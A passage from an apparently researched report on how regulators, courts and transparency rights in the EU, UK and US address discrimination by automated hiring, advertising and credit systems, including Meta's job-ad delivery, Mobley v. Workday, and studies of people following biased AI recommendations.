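**The French decision** followed on 10 October 2025, when the Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman that also handles discrimination complaints, found that Meta's system treated users differently by sex and that this was indirect discrimination. According to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, the Defender recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make job adverts non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report what they had done. The Defender can publicise a refusal and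 submit its view to a court, but it cannot order Meta to change the algorithm. Meta replied that it disagreed and was "assessing our options".

Both bodies called the practice indirect discrimination, which gives Meta more room to justify it. They might also have considered direct discrimination, since Meta acknowledged that sex could be an input.

Meta had already built a remedy in the United States under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing adverts. The system compares the people who see an advert with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce differences between the two groups. Meta later extended it to US job and credit adverts. Dotto reports that Global Witness called the failure to make the same changes worldwide "outrageous". A US court could enforce the settlement, whereas the Dutch and French bodies could only make recommendations.

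The AI Office may eventually have more leverage. The AI Act lists systems for placing targeted job adverts as high-risk, and Facebook is a very large platform. If its delivery algorithm falls within that category, the Office could impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make Meta obey an order. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion, the maximum would be roughly $22 million a day. But the Act exempts systems already on the market from most of its high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly, so Meta might argue that its existing algorithm is exempt.

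### The United Kingdom's divided regulators

Global Witness also complained about Facebook's job adverts in Britain, where it had to approach two regulators. It sent the discrimination argument to the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the data-protection argument to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The Commission had a budget of £17.1 million in 2023–24 and about 200 staff for all its work on equality and human rights, while the ICO had about 1,000 staff.

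The ICO has examined more hiring products than most regulators have. In November 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names, usually without the candidates' knowledge. Such guesses are too unreliable for checking how an individual was treated. Some vendors had also collected far more personal data than they needed and kept it indefinitely.

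The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. That is a better result than New York got by requiring employers to publish audits, because the ICO could see how the products worked and tell the vendors what to change. But participation was voluntary, so the worst companies may not have taken part. The ICO did not publish impact ratios that would let an applicant judge a particular tool. It also has no authority to decide whether a vendor or employer has broken equality law, so the Commission or a tribunal would have to deal with a recruiter who used one of those filters to exclude women.

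Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, examined the wider regulatory system in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The report draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The Committee heard about tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some harms and none responsible for coordinating them.

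The Committee also objects that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to find the fault. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, could not explain its own search results because the vendor would not tell it how the ranking worked.

The Committee's main recommendations are:

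- a dedicated AI Bill;
- a new AI regulator;
- a ban on the most dangerous uses, with rules for others that reflect their risk;
- strong sanctions for organisations whose use of AI damages human rights.

A parliamentary committee can't make the government legislate. The government had two months to respond, until mid-November 2026. The Committee was somewhat encouraged that the new prime minister had decided to give the minister for AI a seat at Cabinet meetings, though a minister charged with promoting AI may not welcome a regulator with power to ban it.

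The Committee blames divided responsibility, which explains why a complainant has to write two letters but not why job screening software can go unexamined, since both regulators already have legal powers over it. The Commission's small budget and the secrecy of the software matter at least as much, and a new institution would face the same problems unless Parliament gave it money and a right to information.

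### Federal and state enforcement in the United States

The United States divides responsibility by sector. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles employment discrimination, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and banking regulators cover lending, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development covers housing. The Justice Department can sue in several of these areas, and the Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair or deceptive business practices.

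A worker normally begins by filing a charge with the EEOC, which can demand records from the employer. If the EEOC finds reasonable cause to suspect discrimination, it tries to settle the matter and can then sue. It cannot fine a private employer itself. In the 2024 fiscal year, it received 88,531 new charges and had a budget of about $455 million, or at most about $5,100 per new charge. A statistical analysis of one hiring tool could cost many times that.

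Investigations can also continue for years in private. Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination against women* (2022) announced a charge filed with the EEOC about Facebook's job adverts, alleging discrimination by sex and age. EEOC charges are confidential by law, so the public cannot follow that case as it could the Dutch one.

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement since 2025, leaving more of it to the states. State attorneys general can use civil-rights and consumer-protection laws to demand documents, negotiate settlements and sue. Most states also have a civil rights agency that receives complaints, and some of these agencies can hold hearings and award damages. California's Civil Rights Department has issued rules, in force since October 2025, that expressly apply the state's employment discrimination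 law to automated decisions. The rules also require employers to keep the related records for four years, which makes evidence easier to find.

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used a model to decide who could borrow and on what terms. The model used the "cohort default rate" of each applicant's college, the share of its former students who had defaulted on their loans. Two graduates with the same income and credit record could receive different scores because they had attended different colleges.

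Campbell alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. Earnest had also automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, and had allegedly failed to test its models for disparate impact. The company did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to test its models for unfair outcomes, set up internal controls over them, and report to the attorney general on its compliance.

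Using compulsory access, investigators found that the model used the college's default rate and that nobody had tested its effect. An unsuccessful borrower would have had no realistic way of discovering either fact. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether using the rate was unlawful, and the public never learned how large the gap in approvals was. The terms bind only Earnest, so another lender could use the same input until an attorney general in its own state asked about it.

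### One AI regulator or many?

One argument for a single AI regulator is that expertise is scarce. Few people can both analyse a machine-learning model and present the results as legal evidence, and most equality bodies could not afford to compete for them. When New York City assigned enforcement of its hiring-audit law to a consumer agency without giving it new money or specialists, the agency missed most of the problems that state reviewers later found. A central regulator could spread the cost of a good technical team over many cases, and complainants would not have to work out which body to approach.

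A single regulator could examine a vendor across all its clients, which is how researchers found the repeated rejections at pymetrics. The EU decided to give the AI Office sole responsibility for platforms and certain general-purpose systems on a similar argument, that one regulator should deal with companies whose products reach every member state.

The case for existing regulators is that discrimination depends heavily on context. Deciding whether a lender may use a college's default rate requires an understanding of credit risk, and deciding whether an employer may use a timed game requires an understanding of the job. Financial and labour regulators know how to judge such claims. The laws they already enforce also cover decisions made by people, which matters because a caseworker, a spreadsheet and a neural network can all produce the same unfair result. A specialist AI regulator would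 spend part of its time deciding what counts as AI, and companies would have a reason to describe their products as something else, as New York employers seem to have done.

Concentrating power in a single regulator also makes enforcement easier to stop and leaves victims more dependent on one government's priorities. US federal agencies changed their approach to disparate impact within about a year of a presidential order, but the Massachusetts attorney general could still finish the Earnest case.

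The two sides partly disagree about what existing regulators lack. If they lack technical skill, regulators can share expertise without merging. Since 2023, the Dutch data protection authority has had a unit that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The unit's budget was due to rise from €1 million to €3.6 million by 2026. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for data protection, competition, communications and finance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission is not a member, which is an odd omission for work on biased systems.

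Sharing specialists will not help public bodies much if they lack legal power. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had enough evidence and legal knowledge to rule against one of the world's largest technology companies, but could not make it change anything in the Netherlands. In a case like that, the power to issue binding orders, or to send a finding to an authority that must act on it or explain its refusal, would help more than a new regulator. A new body is easier to justify where no regulator has jurisdiction over the vendor, or where none can compare the vendor's results across employers. A government could fill both gaps with a central technical unit that has its own right to vendors' data and must run tests for other regulators on request. Those regulators would still decide whether the results amount to discrimination.

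## Can courts hold vendors and deployers liable?

The Dutch and French equality bodies could only ask Meta to change how it delivers job adverts. A court can order a company to change its system and compensate the people it harmed, but only if someone brings a case and proves it. In the United States, the claimant usually has to prove disparate impact.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

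Congress wrote the steps for proving disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The claimant must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes a significantly worse result for a protected group. If an employer uses a résumé scorer, a test and an interview, a gap in final hires is not usually enough, because the claimant has to show which of the three produced it. But if nobody can separate the parts of a decision process for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice, which could help claimants challenge software assembled from several companies' components.

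The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For a scoring model, this usually takes a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores do the job better. An employer that bought its software often has to rely on the vendor's study, and a score that predicts performance at one company may not predict it at another.

If the employer proves this, the claimant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

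Age claims are easier to defend against. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an employer accused of disparate impact by age can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The employer can use this defence even if a fairer alternative was available.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply for a job, and half of each group would do it well. The employer can interview 400 people and has two models to choose from:

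| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 250, of whom 200 are suitable | 200, of whom 175 are suitable |
| Black applicants selected | 150, all suitable | 200, of whom 175 are suitable |
| Suitable people among the 400 selected | 350 | 350 |
| Applicants classified correctly | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Each model rejects 150 suitable people and selects 50 unsuitable ones. The employer loses nothing by choosing model B, and Black applicants gain 50 interviews.

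Equally accurate models can harm different people because accuracy depends only on how many mistakes a model makes. The choice of inputs, the treatment of missing data and even the random values at the start of training can change who suffers those mistakes without changing the total. For example, penalizing gaps in employment might predict performance as well as penalizing frequent job changes, but it would fall harder on women who took time out to raise children.

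Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about who should have to look for a fairer model. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for one. Companies have the data and usually train many candidate models anyway, whereas a rejected applicant would have to rebuild the system from outside. Such searches can work. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had used open-source software to find alternatives to some credit-card lenders' models. The alternatives appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well.

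Opponents reply that Title VII puts the burden of showing an alternative on the claimant, and that a search for alternatives could go on indefinitely because another model is always possible. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that, with hindsight, someone can almost always find a fairer model for a fixed set of people, but it may not be fairer to the next applicants.

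There is also a legal objection that choosing a model because of its racial effects is itself disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. But the Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. Comparing models before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, though the Court has not ruled on algorithms.

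Without a duty to search, companies have a reason not to, because a claimant may obtain any comparison of gaps they make. New York employers have the same reason not to commission an audit.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading U.S. test of vendor liability is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected for every one, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. His résumé showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his age and race.

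Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was a software vendor and not an employer. US discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates.

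Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers use it without knowing this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination if they didn't know. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. But she would not treat a company that sells spreadsheets as an agent when an employer uses one to filter out applicants over 40, because the spreadsheet has no role in choosing whom to hire.

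Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing of unequal effects would not show that Workday wanted them. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed.

At this stage a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make a plausible case. Lin relied partly on the number of rejections, which would be weak evidence at trial. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. If every application had the average 7.6% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers.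 If the jobs were more competitive and each application had a 2% chance, the chance of getting no offers would be 13%.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people must choose to join. It covered people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations". She held that the central question, whether Workday's recommendations disadvantage older applicants, was the same for all of them.

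The only immediate effect of the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) was that applicants would be told about the case and could join it. The court applied a low standard, and Workday remained free to challenge the collective after discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, notes that Judge Lin refers to Workday's "AI recommendation system" for most of the opinion without defining it. The lack of a definition became important later because the challenged features differ.

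Workday next argued that the federal age-discrimination statute allows only employees, not job applicants, to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), and found the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants can bring such claims persuasive. A higher court could still side with Workday, which would end the age claim regardless of what the software did.

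Lin also dismissed the disability claim of another plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, who had not explained how the software could disadvantage her. The plaintiffs then alleged that such tools can use medical leave and employment gaps as proxies for illness. On 22 June, Lin let the disability claim proceed.

The June ruling also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a California vendor may therefore face claims from applicants who live and seek work in other states. That law also makes the vendor liable for its own conduct, so applicants need not first prove a case against an employer.

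The latest dispute is over who may sue together. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants defined by race, sex, age and disability. In a class action, unlike a collective action, a court can rule for people who never joined. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

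The outcome may depend on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court ruled that about 1.5 million women could not sue Wal-Mart together, because thousands of local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions. The Court said a biased test given to every applicant would be different, because it would raise a common question. The plaintiffs compare Workday's software to such a test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday replies that the three features at issue came from two different companies, that each employer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject.

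Workday's strongest point is that many of the plaintiffs may never have been scored. Of the roughly 600 employers named in their declarations, only 112 had enabled a challenged feature. Workday also argues, much less persuasively, that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled such a feature. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the software made things worse for older applicants generally. A useful comparison would need the results of all applicants, including those who were hired.

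Such a comparison also needs people's ages, which the data from discovery don't include, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. In an earlier age discrimination case against Google, a court told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates as a stand-in for age, but only to decide whom to notify.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies wrongdoing and told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability, which rebuts a claim of intentional discrimination better than one of disparate impact. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarizes a bias analysis, but the analysis covers one feature and uses data from September 2025 to February 2026, while the proposed classes span six years.

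### Vendor, model supplier and employer

Mobley's complaint also alleges that Workday's tools draw on pymetrics assessments. Workday's lawyers said in court, without offering evidence, that the feature only connects employers to other companies' software. An applicant who fails at this stage may therefore have dealt with an employer, a platform and an assessment company but know the name of only one.

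Sharma and Molamohammadi examine such arrangements in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). The paper reviews research and regulation and contains no new measurements, but it usefully explains how responsibility gets lost. Hiring systems combine parts such as a résumé parser (which extracts facts from a document), a ranking model and a cut-off score, and testing each part alone can miss discrimination by the system as a whole.

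Suppose women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate. Every stage clears the 0.8 threshold, but the overall ratio does not:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

Once someone finds the gap, the companies may be unable to trace its cause, because each sees only its own part of the system. Even if they can, the employer that has to fix the problem can't change the vendor's model, and the vendor can't change the employer's cut-off. The evidence may also be gone, since vendors may not keep old versions of a model and employers may not record their settings.

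Sharma and Molamohammadi propose that contracts state who must correct which kind of bias, how quickly and at whose expense. They also propose that companies log the software version, settings and threshold behind each screening decision. A contract can divide the cost between two companies, but it does not bind the applicant. The logs would probably help claimants more, because they can show whether the tool scored a particular person at all, which is now in dispute for thousands of people in the Workday case.

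Their paper also argues that existing law worsens the gaps by assuming that employers control hiring from end to end. The 2024 Workday ruling partly addresses this by treating a vendor as an employer for the functions it takes over, but the ruling may not reach companies further up the chain. A company that supplies a general-purpose language model to a hiring vendor would probably compare itself to the spreadsheet maker in Judge Lin's example. A claimant would reply that a language model can rank candidates and a spreadsheet doesn't. The ruling doesn't settle whether the comparison is right.

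Vendor liability also doesn't excuse the employer. Courts have long held that employers cannot escape discrimination law by outsourcing hiring, and Connecticut now has a statute to that effect. Since 1 October 2026, employers there cannot use their reliance on automated technology as a defense to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

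### The federal retreat

In 2024 the EEOC supported Mobley in court and cited its since-deleted guidance on hiring software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). On 23 April 2025, three weeks before Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact, though workers whose charges it closes can still sue.

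The administration argues that disparate impact treats almost any statistical gap as presumptively unlawful, so employers avoid liability by balancing their workforces by race instead of hiring on merit. The order calls this incompatible with equal treatment of individuals under the Constitution. Defenders of the doctrine answer that a gap is only the start of a case, since the employer can still justify its test. They add that the doctrine also catches intentional discrimination that nobody put in writing.

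Both sides are describing a real effect. A cautious employer may well aim for a ratio of 0.8 to avoid an expensive defence, even if it would win. But without the doctrine, an employer could keep using a model that excludes a group for no useful reason, as long as nobody intended the exclusion.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made the same change for lending in a rule issued in April 2026 and in force since 21 July. The rule removes disparate impact from the Bureau's regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Bureau mainly argues that the Act has no equivalent to the phrases about effects in the employment and housing statutes, which the Supreme Court has read as covering disparate impact. Critics point to reports from the 1970s in which congressional committees said they expected regulators to apply an effects test to credit, and to the regulation itself, which had reflected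 that view for almost 50 years.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers disparate impact. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of such statutes, so the Bureau's rule cannot settle the question. But the statute still protects a lender that follows a Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

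The effects of the retreat depend on whether private people can sue:

- **Employment:** Title VII expressly provides for disparate-impact claims, and only Congress can repeal it.
- **Housing and mortgages:** The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so a mortgage applicant has a route that doesn't depend on the credit statute.
- **Other credit:** Applicants for credit cards and car loans have lost the regulation's support and must rely on a contested reading of the statute, or on state law.
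- **Federally funded programmes:** The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people cannot sue under the disparate-impact regulations for these programmes. If federal agencies don't act against a biased welfare-fraud score, a claimant generally needs proof of intent or another law.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. According to Mills, Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in employment decisions when it has a discriminatory effect. California's law now applies to Workday. State enforcement continues, though the Justice Department and the company xAI have challenged Colorado's AI law in court.

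The retreat could still affect private cases. Judge Lin gave some weight to the EEOC's view that applicants can bring age claims, and the EEOC could abandon that view. Claimants also lose the help of an agency that has investigators and can demand records before anyone files a suit.

### The burden of proof in Europe

European claimants don't have to prove the whole of the first step. Under the EU equality directives, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. Requirements compare as follows:

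| | US employment: race or sex | US employment: age | EU indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap and its cause | Claimant proves both | Claimant proves both | Claimant establishes facts that suggest them |
| Justification | Employer proves business necessity | Employer proves a reasonable factor other than age | Employer proves a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Claimant proves that one exists and the employer refused it | Does not defeat the defence | Employer must deal with it when proving necessity |

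The last row matters for the dispute over searching for fairer models. The EU rule on justification may already encourage the kind of search that American scholars want to require, because a European employer can hardly show that a biased model was necessary if it never considered another one.

A trade-union case against the delivery company Deliveroo shows how the burden of proof can work against a company that uses an algorithm. Deliveroo's software in Italy let riders with better reliability scores book shifts earlier. Riders lost points for missing a shift or cancelling late for any reason, including a strike. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that this indirectly discriminated against riders who went on strike, and ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000. The unions sued in their own name. They didn't need to inspect the code because the rule and its effect on strikers were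 clear without it.

Outsiders can point to no such rule in most screening models. In *Meister* (2012), a software developer in Germany suspected that a company had rejected her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin. She asked for the file of the person it had hired, hoping to show that she was better qualified. The EU Court of Justice held that the equality directives gave her no right to that information. A national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination, but did not have to treat it as enough on its own.

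An earlier case, *Danfoss* (1989), is more helpful to claimants. Danfoss, a Danish employer, had a pay system so opaque that staff could not tell why they earned what they did. The Court held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system was fair. The same reasoning could apply to an opaque algorithm, but claimants would need the average result for each group. A rejected applicant knows only their own result, and European employers often have no data on ethnicity from which to calculate the averages.

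The European Commission proposed a partial remedy in 2022, a directive on AI liability that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claimants therefore depend heavily on outside tests, like those that created the presumption against Meta, and on help from unions and equality bodies.

### What lawsuits deliver, and how slowly

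Discovery gives American claimants information that an audit law rarely produces. A New York bias audit has to report selection rates, but not which employers turned on a particular feature or what other models the vendor considered. Workday had to give the plaintiffs its customer list, and they have sought its bias audits and the underlying data. The public sees only part of this, because courts often let companies keep commercial documents confidential.

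Lawsuits against vendors can also produce compensation and changes to a product. In 2022, tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants for landlords. They alleged that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit history and ignoring housing vouchers, which pay much of the holder's rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts validated the score.

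Individual payments can be small. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case alleging that its software had rejected more than 200 applicants because of their age. That is at most about $1,800 each on average. The case was unusually easy to prove, since one applicant had applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only with the more recent one. In disparate-impact cases, Title VII allows back pay and court orders, but not damages for distress or punitive damages, both of which require proof of intent.

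The greatest drawback of lawsuits is how long they take. The Workday plaintiffs were due to file their class motion in January 2026, but a week before the deadline their lawyers asked for another six months. They blamed Workday for handing over documents late. Lin's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) put much of the blame on the lawyers, who had received the customer list in October 2025 but had not demanded evidence from any customer. She questioned whether they had the resources to represent possibly hundreds of millions of people. The lawyers filed the motion eight months late.

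Lin will hear arguments on the class and the collective on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. She will then decide who may sue together, and any trial on whether the software discriminates will come later.

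## Do notices, explanations and human review protect the people affected?

Few people can spend years in court over a rejection, as Derek Mobley did. Many laws therefore give people rights that are quicker to use against the organisation that made the decision. Depending on the law, the organisation must tell them that it used an algorithm, give reasons, correct wrong data or have a member of staff reconsider the decision. People can use these rights without proving or even suspecting discrimination.

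US credit law has relied partly on explanations and review since the 1970s. A lender that refuses a loan must state its main reasons, and a credit-reporting company must investigate an entry that a borrower disputes. Newer laws extend this approach to automated decisions in general, but they differ over how much human involvement exempts a decision.

| | EU data-protection law (GDPR) | EU AI Act | California privacy rules |
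|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Those "based solely on automated processing" | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides | Those in which software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment |
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, before use |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Correction | Yes | No separate right | Yes, under the state's general privacy law |
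| Human review | Yes, where the law allows the automated decision at all | No right to a new decision, though trained staff must oversee the system | An opt-out or an appeal, with an exception for hiring |
| Start | 2018 | Notice from 2 December 2027; the date for explanations is open to dispute | 1 January 2027 |

### The GDPR and two credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR bans purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to get human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

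The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company can have a clerk approve each result and say that a person decided. The German credit agency SCHUFA instead said that its clients made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret. Lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates a score, so nobody had to explain it.

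In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition on automated decisions of this kind, which applies whether or not anyone objects.

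The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor if employers nearly always follow its "do not recommend" results. But the judgment doesn't set a percentage for how often they must do so, so a vendor whose clients overrule it in one case out of five could argue that they don't draw on its results strongly enough for the judgment to apply.

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), was about what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information that suggested very good credit, and said it had given certain personal details "equal weighting". The Court held that CK had a right to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, in a form an ordinary person could understand. A mathematical formula would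 not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might instead say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A company that withholds information as a trade secret or to protect other people's data must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. In the Austrian case, an expert wanted a year's worth of scores, most of them presumably other people's, to check whether the company's explanation was true. Anyone testing for discrimination would need such a list to compare groups, but the claimant, CK, had no guarantee of seeing it. CK had won a final ruling on the explanation in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court answered in February 2025.

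In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026) objects that the new wording would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The current Article 22 applies unless Parliament and the member states adopt a new version.

### Article 86 and California's rules

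Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, whether or not they are "solely" automated, so a clerk's signature makes no difference. The person affected can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but has no right under the article to a new decision. The right to an explanation applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

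People also have to know that they can ask for an explanation. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them, but the 2026 amendments delayed that duty until December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original start date of August 2026 appears to stand. But the amendments also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to any system.

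California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that use this technology for significant decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education or health care have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules are separate from the state's employment discrimination rules. A business must explain its use of the technology beforehand, answer requests about how it reached a particular decision, and let people opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision.

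The rules define human involvement more strictly than most. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. But if the reviewer meets these requirements, the technology falls outside the rules, and the applicant loses the notice, the explanation and the opt-out. The business decides for itself whether its technology is covered, as New York employers do under the audit law.

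The rules also exempt employers from offering an opt-out if a hiring tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, but a rejected applicant has no practical way to check either condition. The rules don't cover public agencies. Colorado's replacement AI law, which also starts on 1 January 2027, relies on the same kinds of rights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

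### People choosing beside a biased machine

All these laws assume that a person would notice and correct an unfair result. Many employers seem to assume it too. University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant screened candidates for four jobs, with four minutes per job to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates for each job were equally qualified. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and their names and student societies signalled their race. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose.

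Participants first chose without any help. They then saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had written. One set was neutral, one had a moderate racial bias and one had a severe bias. The moderate level matched the bias that the researchers had measured in three real language models, or reversed it. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to take two people from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often white candidates got the majority. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

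| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even those who later called the recommendations poor or unimportant often followed them. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

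The design made the AI easy to follow, though. The qualified candidates were equally good and participants had to favour one group, so they could accept the recommendation without rejecting a better candidate. The experiment shows that people follow a biased AI when choosing between equally good candidates, but not that they would reject a clearly better one on its recommendation. Each participant also saw each level of bias only once, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. The researchers analysed 1,526 of 2,300 trials, after dropping those in which participants chose the unqualified candidate and others affected by a setup error.

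The university's summary also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations. None of the pairwise comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it is a weak basis for a training programme. Wilson, Sim and colleagues cite a more promising result from 2024, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the recommendations were biased.

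### Danish recruiters who looked further

A field study from Denmark points the other way. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an algorithm suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list or search for themselves instead. They did not see candidates' names, photos or sex.

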